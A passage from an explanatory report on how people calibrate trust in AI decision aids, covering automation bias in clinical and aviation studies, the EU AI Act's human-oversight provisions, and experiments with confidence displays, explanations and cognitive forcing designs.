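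With the reassuring design, the doctor follows the tool in 23 disagreements instead of 14, which gains her four correct answers and loses her five. Before the change, she was twice as likely to follow the tool when it was right as when it was wrong. Now she follows it about two-thirds of the time whether it is right or wrong, so she is no better than chance at telling when to follow it. A developer who measured only how often doctors took the advice would still count the new design as an improvement.

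A doctor with better discrimination is better at telling good advice from bad. She follows the tool in 17 of the cases where they disagree, fewer than with the reassuring design, but gets six more cases right.

### Relying too much or on the wrong cases

With the reassuring design, it is unclear whether the doctor relies on the tool too much or too little. She scores below the tool, which suggests that she should follow it more, but 8 of her 15 avoidable mistakes come from following it when it was wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, find the same contradiction in published experiments and attribute it to judging reliance by whether each piece of advice turned out to be correct.

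Guo and colleagues propose to separate how much a person relies on the AI from how well she chooses when to do so. Her level of reliance is the share of disagreements in which she takes the AI's answer. The right level is that of a perfectly rational person who has the same information and wants the best expected result. Guo and colleagues then calculate the best score anyone could get at her actual level of reliance. The difference between this score and the best score at any level is the loss from relying too much or too little. The difference between this score and her own is the loss from poor discrimination, or choosing badly when to rely on the AI.

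If the X-rays contain enough information for a perfect reader to always know whether the doctor or the tool is right, the best score is 92, and the doctor's losses are as follows.

| | Disagreements in which she follows the tool | Best score at that level | Her score | Loss from the wrong level | Loss from poor discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 14 of 34 | 84 | 78 | 8 | 6 |
| With the reassuring design | 23 of 34 | 91 | 77 | 1 | 14 |
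| With better discrimination | 17 of 34 | 87 | 83 | 5 | 4 |

The reassuring design brings her reliance almost exactly to the ideal of 22 out of 34, but she does worse. Getting the overall amount of trust right is therefore not enough if people trust the AI in the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalyzed an experiment in which people answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help. The participants followed the AI somewhat more than they should have, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the reduction came from following it on the wrong questions. These estimates depend on what a perfect reader could have known, which nobody can observe directly, so the researchers calculated upper and lower limits for it and reached the same conclusions with both.

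### What this concedes to the aim of raising trust

Blindly trusting a tool can produce better results than using poor judgment. In the X-ray example, a doctor who always followed the tool would score 80, which is better than she did at first, when she used her judgment with some success.

Schoeffer and colleagues prove that in yes-or-no decisions, if an AI is right more than half the time and people cannot tell its good advice from its bad, their expected accuracy rises steadily with the share of advice they follow. If the AI is right 70% of the time, people who follow a random 70% of its advice can expect to be right 58% of the time, compared with 70% if they follow all of it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found experimentally that written explanations improved people's decisions by two to four percentage points, with no sign that they helped anyone tell right advice from wrong.

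People are often poor judges of when an AI is right. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, which Guo and colleagues reanalyzed, the AI was so much better than the participants that they would have done better to accept all its answers, whatever help they had in judging them. A campaign that told them to do so would have improved their results.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that reliance should be judged by whether it was a good strategy at the time, not by how each case turned out. If a person is usually right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, she should follow the AI when she is unsure, even though judging by outcomes would count this as overreliance in the rare cases where the AI is wrong. Similarly, two loan applications may be identical in every observable respect, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. If the AI gave the bank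 the same advice on both, it would be odd to say that the bank was right to follow it in the first case and wrong in the second.

However, the concession applies only if the AI is better than the person in the cases where they disagree. If the doctor scored 80 and the tool 70, following it blindly would lower her score to 70. So before a government encourages people to follow a system, it needs to know how well they do without it, as well as how accurate the system is. If the tool is better and nobody can tell where it fails, even a policy of matching trust to trustworthiness supports persuading doctors to follow it.

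A campaign to raise trust may also do harm if it only partly succeeds. The doctor scores 78 before the reassuring design and would score 80 if she trusted the tool completely, but she scores 77 when the design raises her trust only part of the way. Unlike people who have no ability to tell when the tool is right, people who have some can lose it before they gain the full benefit of following the tool.

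Someone who trusts an AI blindly can also never do better than the AI, whereas the doctor with better discrimination scores 83. Blind trust offers no protection if the tool gets worse, either. Suppose an update made the tool wrong in 12 of the 22 cases that only it used to get right. A doctor who always followed it would then score 68, less than she would score alone, and she would see no sign of the problem in her own behavior. Fok and Weld add that if an AI is much better than its users and they merely accept its recommendations, it is naive to think that they are overseeing it. In that case, a hospital might as well let the tool decide and have someone else test it.

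### Decisions with no known right answer

All these measures require someone to know which answers were right. Benk and Sokol argue that researchers have stretched calibrated trust to decisions where nobody can know this. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She was right to believe the AI, but she might have done better to ask a different question, such as whether to wait or turn back.

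Benk and Sokol also object that the framework of Guo and colleagues works only once someone has settled what the options are and how much each result is worth. An AI may also change what its users want, and therefore the standard by which they judge its advice. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and some decisions in the report's examples come close to being well defined. A hospital can compare fracture software's results with later scans. But a company that uses AI to choose employees never learns how the people it rejected would have done, so it cannot count how often the software was right about them.

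## Automation bias and human oversight

A doctor who trusts fracture-detection software too much can make two kinds of error, both forms of automation bias. If the software leaves a broken wrist unmarked, she may not look closely enough to find the break herself, which psychologists call an *omission error*. If the software marks a healthy bone as broken, she may put the wrist in a cast even though the X-ray shows no break, which is a *commission error*.

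Omission errors come mainly from reduced attention. A busy doctor who trusts the software will spend less time on X-rays it has already analyzed. Saving that time is much of the reason for buying the software, and it does no harm when the software is right. But when the software misses a fracture, nothing on the screen draws her attention back to it. She may treat the absence of a mark as evidence that the bone is sound, as many clinicians in the survey of fracture software did.

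The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on advanced AI, explains that people may make commission errors, following wrong advice, either because they overlook signs of an error or because they consider the system a better judge than themselves. In the second case, a doctor may notice that the bone looks sound and still put on the cast.

### How reliable systems catch people out

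People get few reminders to check a system that is nearly always right. Suppose a doctor takes two minutes to check the software's reading of an X-ray, and checking always reveals a mistake if there is one. If the software gets one X-ray in ten wrong, she will find a mistake for every 20 minutes of checking, on average. If it gets one in a thousand wrong, she will need more than 33 hours of checking to find each mistake. Checking less is then partly sensible, but she will be out of the habit when the software does make a mistake.

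A better system can therefore produce worse results. For example, a hospital's software might miss 100 of every 1,000 fractures, and its wary doctors might catch 90 of those, leaving 10 patients untreated. If a new version misses only 20, but the doctors trust it and catch only 5 of them, 15 patients go untreated. The new version would help patients only if the doctors caught more than half of the fractures it missed. If a publicity campaign had produced the same trust in the old version, the doctors would have caught only 25 of the 100 it missed, leaving 75 patients untreated.

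A version that missed 5 fractures in 1,000 would leave patients better off even if the doctors caught none of the missed fractures. The danger is greatest when a system is reliable enough that people stop checking it but still makes too many mistakes to be used unchecked.

### From misuse and disuse to automation bias

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's 1997 paper *Humans and Automation* gave researchers the terms *misuse*, for overreliance on automation, and *disuse*, for the neglect of useful automation. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and even an accurate alarm can produce a lot of them when real faults are rare. Suppose a cockpit alarm sounds for 99% of real faults and for 1% of checks when nothing is wrong. If one check in 1,000 involves a real fault, only about one alarm in 11 will be real, and pilots may learn to ignore them all.

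Parasuraman and Riley also described the *abuse* of automation, in which designers and managers automate a task without regard for the people left in charge of it. For example, a hospital might install X-ray software and then give its doctors no time to check the results. The doctors would be misusing the software, but mostly because of their managers' decision.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Aviation Today (2000) reports that the researchers split 80 student volunteers into two groups and gave only one group the computer. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students could always check it against accurate gauges. Students with the computer missed roughly 40% of the events it failed to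 report, while those with only the gauges missed about 3% of these events. When the computer recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

*Automation*, a report on this research for NASA, adds that the computer modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly. Because both groups faced the same events, the report attributes the omission errors to the computer rather than to general carelessness. The experiment shows how badly people can do when an aid fails, but whether they would be better off without the aid depends on how often it fails.

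### Doctors given wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had prepared. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish the product's credibility, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

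In a later study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, both with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The table compares the two studies.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was right | Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was wrong | Brain scans called clear without AI | The same scans called clear with a false alarm |
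|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience protected readers in the brain-scan study and partly protected them in the mammogram study. The brain-scan study found no effect on very experienced readers, but each percentage in its columns comes from only 30 readings. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers the mammogram study the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, but warns against applying the study's figures to ordinary practice because the AI was simulated. An error rate of 30% would also be high for a medical product.

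The least experienced radiologists rated about 62% of the last 40 mammograms correctly. They would have scored 70% by accepting every suggestion from the supposed AI, but they rejected some of its correct suggestions and followed most of its wrong ones. Only the most experienced group scored above 70%, at about 71%.

Chatbots can mislead even doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that included this skill. They could consult diagnoses from OpenAI's GPT-4o alongside their usual sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the GPT-4o diagnoses for three of the cases.

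Doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If all the harm came from the three cases with errors, the loss on those cases was about 28 percentage points. Use of the chatbot was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted it.

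The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. In an earlier study, described in the trade publication McKnight's Senior Living, clinicians working alone made the right diagnosis 73.0% of the time. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3. On these figures, a hospital would need to be about 80% sure that its model was not systematically biased before it could expect the model to improve accuracy.

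### People who discount good advice

Other experiments have found that people are more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the United States Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. Participants received randomly assigned suggestions, some right and some wrong. Following a wrong suggestion counted as automation bias, and rejecting a right one counted as algorithm aversion. The rate of automation bias was 3.9% in one group and 9.0% in the other, and algorithm aversion was significantly more common than automation bias in both.

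However, the experiment covered only commission errors. In some conditions the participants also had no way to work out the right answer, so those who followed wrong advice weren't ignoring evidence against it.

Aversion may be strongest among experts. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject have found it, with the largest effect among highly trained people such as doctors. It also describes research in which AI alone did better than people, and adding a person to check its work made the results significantly worse. This finding weakens the case for laws that rely on human oversight, at least if the aim is accuracy.

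*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that AI improved performance overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in about 7% of cases. These reversals were not more frequent under time pressure, although there may have been too few to detect a difference. The researchers suspect time pressure made the errors more severe, because people under pressure moved closer to the AI's wrong answers.

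Doctors may also be harder to sway in real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial of a chatbot that assisted with referrals to specialists. If doctors had simply copied the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have differed from those of doctors without it. The researchers tried to tell the two sets of notes apart by computer and did little better than chance. They call this compelling evidence against direct copying. But the notes could also have been similar because the chatbot mostly agreed with the doctors, and the comparison does not show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

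The choice of participants explains some of the disagreement between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they have little reason to check the AI's output. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. But the radiologists in the mammogram study were experts doing a familiar task, and they still made many mistakes.

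The same people can follow bad AI advice and reject good AI advice, as the clinicians tested by Choudhury and colleagues did. Warning them against trusting AI too much could reduce the first error but increase the second.

### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act relies on human overseers to limit the harm from high-risk systems. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply each system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on the output automatically or too much.

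The 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change this wording but delayed the date from which providers must comply. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which would normally include fracture-detection software. Systems on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission can also limit how far the article applies to products for which other EU safety laws give equivalent protection.

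Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that it assigns responsibility to the right party. Article 14 requires only the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions, to enable awareness of automation bias. But workload, training and working conditions also affect the bias, and the hospital or company that uses the system controls those. Users of high-risk systems have a separate duty to choose competent and trained overseers, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should interpret this duty as covering automation bias too.

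Providers might read the requirement as a duty only to print a warning. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this interpretation because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. But it would be hard to prove that a provider had failed to comply, because a single bad decision rarely shows automation bias. An unbiased person could have made the same mistake.

People sometimes disagree about whether a decision was bad. Suppose software selects three of ten women and four of ten men for job interviews, and its provider defines fairness as choosing women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The actual figure is 75%, so the software fails the provider's test. An overseer may still think the selection fair after reading the applications, and a court applying discrimination law might agree or disagree with her. Nobody can say whether she was wrong to accept the software's choices until someone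 settles which standard applies.

The Act also lets some systems avoid the requirement altogether. A provider can decide for itself that a system in a sensitive field is not high-risk, for example because it is not meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may follow such a system anyway because of automation bias.

EU data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, already provides another test. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the final decision depended decisively on the automated score, regardless of whether a person had the power to decide differently. A bank whose staff always follow the score could therefore be making automated decisions under this law, even if every employee understands automation bias.

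### Whether awareness helps

Experiments give only partial support to a law based on awareness. In a study of two-person crews and people working alone, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This may be because a trained person can question the system's advice but has nothing to question when the system misses a problem. If so, warnings would do little to help a patient whose fracture the software failed to mark.

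The crews made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. This finding is relevant to Article 14's stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, though national or EU law can exempt the police and border authorities. Separate checks may work better than teamwork. If each checker independently caught half of the false matches, together they would catch three-quarters. But if both were inclined to believe the software, they would tend to miss the same ones.

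Accountability has also had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Those who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Some pilots also remembered seeing signs they would have expected but that had not been there. An overseer may therefore sincerely but wrongly report that she checked a result, which also makes Article 14 harder to enforce.

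Doctors in the Pakistani trial were still swayed by bad advice after 20 hours of training. The training may have helped, but the trial could not show this because it had no untrained doctors for comparison. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for students earlier in their training, in the second year of medical school. They attend a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then work with a chatbot. The paper notes that little research has measured automation bias at this stage.

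Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can mislead because it may hide the variety of causes behind these errors. They note that organizations favor training and new procedures, which do not address all of those causes. A tired doctor with too many X-rays to read may know about automation bias and still miss a fracture. A lighter workload or redesigned software might help her more than another warning about it.

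### Uptake and vigilance in one law

The AI Act is meant to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI and to keep overseers alert to the AI's mistakes. These aims conflict when the people who are supposed to embrace a system must also monitor it, and Zanotti's concern about monitoring applies in such cases.

A randomized experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, illustrates the conflict. Participants did a labeling task with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. They corrected fewer mistakes when correcting them took extra effort, and people with more favorable attitudes towards AI also corrected fewer. The second result is only a correlation, because the researchers did not change anyone's attitudes, but it agrees with the Melbourne survey's finding that employees who trusted AI more were less critical of its output. A campaign to make the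 public more favorable to AI would also reach the doctors, recruiters and loan officers who oversee it.

The effort of checking creates a similar conflict over money. Suppose a doctor needs three minutes to read an X-ray herself and one minute to approve the software's reading. Over 100 X-rays, the software saves her 200 minutes. If she also reads every X-ray properly herself, it saves her no time. A hospital that bought the software to save time has probably not budgeted for those extra readings.

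Providers need customers to have confidence in a system in order to sell it, but Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may find it safest to comply with Article 14 by making overseers too suspicious. The hospital and its patients would then lose the benefit of good advice that overseers rejected. The two researchers suggest that legislators may have accepted this loss because they would rather people made their own mistakes than handed decisions to machines. That choice is defensible, but it limits the benefits that legislators hope to gain from uptake.

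The timetable favors uptake for now, because companies can already sell high-risk systems and many people will be using them before Article 14 applies. The amended duty to support AI literacy already applies, but it expressly does not require companies to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level of literacy.

Uptake is also much easier to measure than vigilance. Sales figures show how many hospitals use a system, but overseers' lapses may go unnoticed until someone gets hurt. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the best standard might be testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias, though they expect legislators to consider this too expensive for every high-risk system. A hospital could run a simple version of this test by occasionally adding X-rays that it knows the software misreads. If its doctors caught only 5 of 20 such mistakes, the hospital would know that its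 oversight was failing, even if every doctor had completed the training.

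## Experiments on matching trust to reliability

Suppose a hospital finds that its doctors miss most of its software's mistakes. It could warn them to trust the software less, but they might then also reject more of its correct readings. It could instead help them see which readings to doubt. Researchers have tested several remedies for misplaced trust, and some change how much people follow an AI system without making them better at telling its good advice from bad.

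### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Much of this research builds on Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of work on trust in people and machines. One of its examples of too much trust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not notice that an automated navigation system had failed. It illustrates too little trust with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

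Lee and See use calibration and resolution in the senses explained earlier, and add a third property, *specificity*. Trust has high functional specificity if it differs between the parts of a system, as when a doctor trusts X-ray software on wrists but not on ribs. It has high temporal specificity if it keeps up with short-term changes in what the system can do. For example, the doctor might trust the software less on a day when the X-ray machine produces blurred images.

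Trust can be right on average and still lack specificity. Suppose the software is right about 95% of wrists and 65% of ribs, and the doctor reads equal numbers of each. If she expects it to be right 80% of the time on both, her overall estimate is correct, but she trusts it too little on wrists and too much on ribs. A campaign to raise or lower her trust in the software as a whole would correct one error and worsen the other.

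People inclined to trust machines are not necessarily worse at noticing their failures. Lee and See describe an experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a test of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. They suggest this may be because trusting people adjust their trust more readily to what a machine can do.

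### Showing the system's confidence

Many AI models can calculate the probability that each of their answers is right. Showing people this probability gives them a reason to trust one answer more than another, which the system's overall accuracy cannot do.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested the idea on 72 online workers. The workers guessed whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, using facts such as age and occupation. On their own they were right 65% of the time, and the model 75%. After each guess, they chose between their own answer and the model's, earning 5 cents if the final answer was right and losing 2 cents if wrong. Some also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

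Workers who did not see these figures followed the model about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who saw them followed it significantly more when its confidence was above 80%. The figures helped people match their reliance to the model's confidence but did not make the final answers more accurate.

The reason seems to be that the model was least sure about the cases people also found hardest. It was more accurate than the workers at every level of confidence, though only narrowly when it was unsure, so workers who kept their own answer because the model's confidence was low were usually making the worse choice. When the model was confident, most workers already agreed with it and had little to gain by switching. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence figures would help more if people knew things the model did not. They tested this by hiding marital status from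 the model for half of the workers, but it made no significant difference. With only nine people in each of eight groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Confidence figures also have to be accurate. Zhang and colleagues checked theirs, but the confidence that language models express can be a poor guide to whether their answers are right. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this confidence in quiz tournaments, where 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer and then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and a written explanation. The team then gave its final answer.

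One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The players correctly said nitrogen. One AI teammate answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. The team kept its answer, but it would have been wrong if it had followed the more confident AI.

Across the tournaments, when players and AI disagreed, choosing an answer by the AI's confidence worked about as well as chance. Players cited confidence as their reason in only 2.2% of the decisions in which they reconsidered an answer, and they were right in about half of those. This was partly because different developers had built the agents, so a score of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. The models are now old, and newer ones may produce more accurate confidence scores. But someone consulting several AI systems would still need the scores on a common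 scale.

### Explanations that persuade

Developers have also hoped that showing people the reasons for an AI's answer would help them notice when the reasons were bad. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested this with about 100 online workers in each group. The workers judged whether beer or Amazon book reviews were positive, or answered law school admission questions. People and the AI were about equally good at each task, so agreeing with the AI more often would do little to raise people's scores.

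On the beer reviews, workers alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. Workers who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than either, at 89%. Some groups also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. They scored 88%, which was not significantly different, and explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

The flat average combined opposite effects on the beer reviews and the law questions, where explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations had mostly made people more willing to agree with the AI. According to Liao and Sundar, this can happen because people who lack the time, motivation or ability to examine a system closely judge it by mental shortcuts, and even a technically sound explanation may lead them to trust it too much.

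The Amazon reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes on these reviews and so learned to rely on it less.

The researchers also designed a version that argued for both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. Workers accepted its uncertain answers less often, but they were no more accurate overall. After doubting the AI, they still had to find the right answer themselves. The design also didn't help them with mistakes the AI made confidently.

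However, 70% of workers on the beer task said the AI's help was useful when it included explanations written by experts, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. The researchers did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. A company choosing between the two designs based on customer satisfaction would probably pick the one with explanations, even though the explanations had not significantly improved decisions.

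A newer experiment, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), had a similar result. Participants answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages, even though the explanation did not make them more accurate. The sample was small, about 27 people judging by the published statistics.

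### Explanations that make checking cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) argues that one reason so many explanations fail is that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. If reading the explanation is as much work as doing the task, they will often just accept the advice.

The researchers tested this theory in five studies with 731 people in total, who tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. For example, a line drawn through a maze lets someone see quickly whether the route runs into a wall. Highlighted words in a beer review save much less effort, because a careful reader still has to read the rest of the review. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

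The quiz tournaments provide some newer support. Gor and colleagues found that teams gave up wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues, which players could check against the question. In one case, one AI teammate agreed with the players' answer with 95% confidence, and the other disagreed with 80% confidence. The players switched to the less confident AI's answer, which was correct, because they trusted its citation more.

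But players also responded to weak signs of correctness. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the explanations. The features that best predicted whether an AI was right included how well it had understood the question and how coherent its reasoning was. Quotations and wording that resembled the question influenced players more. Only one feature, grounding in evidence, was among the leading predictors of both correctness and the players' choices. The researchers did not assign explanations at random, so explanations that cited clues may also have come with easier questions.

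An explanation can make checking easier only if there is something to check. A chatbot that links to a court case saves a lawyer time because she can open the case and read it. But when software fails to mark a fracture, the doctor has nothing to check, so explanations are much better suited to commission errors than to omission errors.

### Making people think before they see the advice

Another remedy makes people think about a problem before they can accept the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) calls such designs *cognitive forcing functions*. In its experiment, people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait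 30 seconds, or click a button to see them.

The researchers analyzed results from 199 people, each of whom tried two designs. The table combines the three forcing designs, so it does not show how well deciding first works by itself.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
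| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people who used them still did much worse than people without AI on the meals the AI got wrong. Overall scores also barely changed. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that people followed its correct advice about 72% of the time when they saw it immediately and 67% of the time with the forcing designs.

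On these estimates, people became better at telling good advice from bad. The gap between how often they followed correct and wrong advice grew from about 8 percentage points to about 19. But they also lost some of the benefit of correct advice, which was three times as common as wrong advice. If people behaved the same way with other systems, the forcing designs would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about one time in five. The true threshold could be quite different, since each average has a margin of error of several points and people would probably treat a better AI differently.

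Participants tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. A company competing for customers therefore has a reason not to adopt them, even if they would prevent mistakes.

The designs also take time. A 30-second wait before every reading would add 50 minutes to a batch of 100 X-rays, a quarter of the time that software saved the doctor in the earlier example. Making her decide first would use up all of that saving. These designs are easier to justify for rare or high-stakes decisions.

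Deciding first can also make people stick to their own answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each additional point of confidence in a participant's first answer lowered the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. The researchers had told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. If it did as well on these questions, accepting every AI answer would have made participants far more accurate.

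The quiz players also answered before seeing the AI's advice, yet they used it well. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always choosing the better of the two AI answers would have given 77.6%. By the researchers' count, teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7% of cases. The players were experienced, discussed each question and wanted to win, so they may have had more reason to reconsider than people working alone online.

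Their main weakness was being swayed by an AI teammate that agreed with them. When one AI teammate repeated the team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct one in 64.5% of cases. A second AI opinion can therefore make a mistake harder to correct, especially since different AI systems may make similar mistakes.

### Telling people about limitations

Governance documents often ask developers to tell users what an AI system cannot do. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of disclosure on 418 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions, some of which were cancerous. For each lesion they saw a cancer score, a reliability score, and a map showing which parts of the image influenced the assessment.

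Before the task, the researchers introduced the AI in one of five ways. One group saw no examples of its assessments, another saw confident ones, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The last group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the AI's assessment of the same lesion.

People who learned about this weakness seem to have trusted the AI more than people who saw no examples. Their estimated average trust in its assessments was about 73 out of 100, compared with 67. Perhaps the disclosure made the developers seem honest or the system seem well tested. But trust in this group did not differ significantly from trust among people who saw the same kinds of examples without the warning, so the examples may have caused some of the increase. The confident and unconfident examples did not lead to different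 levels of trust.

The result is a reason not to assume that disclosure will reduce trust in a flawed system. It does not show whether disclosure helps people tell good advice from bad, because participants only rated the AI's assessments and never had to decide whether to act on them. Disclosure did change how closely trust matched the AI's performance, but only on some of the researchers' measures of performance.

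On average, the particular lesions people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how far their trust was from the AI's actual performance, while the introductions explained about a further 3%. There was no sign that people's trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases. This is unsurprising, because participants were not told the correct diagnoses, and without learning when the AI was wrong, they had little chance of working out how much to trust it.

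### Learning from experience

The quiz players did find out which answers were right, and they got better at picking the correct AI teammate when their two teammates disagreed, from 27.1% of cases to 75.0% over the tournament. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so some of the change may have come from differences between the rounds.

Another part of the game tested whether players knew when to let an AI act alone. AI teammates could answer a question without asking the humans, but if the answer was wrong, the whole team was barred from that question and could lose points. Players could mute an AI for the rest of the game to prevent this. One team muted its AI after it answered "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence, to a question whose answer was Christ.

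Gor and colleagues estimated how each game would have gone if the team had muted its AI at a different time or not at all. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and together the teams captured 79% of the greatest possible gain. But only 9% of mutings came at the best moment. In 73%, the team trusted the AI for slightly too long and may have lost points as a result. In the other 18%, the team gave up on the AI too soon and lost its help for an average of almost 10 questions in a game of 20.

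Feedback is not always enough to protect people, as Jones and colleagues found with their students. Many jobs also provide much less feedback than a quiz. A doctor may not learn for weeks that the software missed a fracture, and may never learn it if the patient goes to another hospital.

### When the measurement produces the mismatch

Software could in principle monitor people's trust as they work and intervene when it seems too high or too low. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a prototype of such a system around a chatbot. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, producing 144 recorded steps.

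At each step, the system scored the person's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness from 0 to 1. The trust score came from questionnaires, ratings and whether the person accepted the chatbot's answers. The trustworthiness score came from a researcher's notes on the chatbot's performance, including mistakes that the researchers had deliberately caused. The system labeled the person as overtrusting if the trust score was higher than the trustworthiness score by more than a set threshold, and as undertrusting if it was lower by more than the same threshold.

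The labels depended heavily on the starting scores. The researchers set the chatbot's trustworthiness at 0.925 because the underlying model had scored 92.5% on a general test of knowledge. Participants' trust started at an average of 0.658, so the system labeled all 15 as undertrusting before the chatbot had answered any questions. Its standard response to that label was to tell users that the system performed well in general and that they could rely on it.

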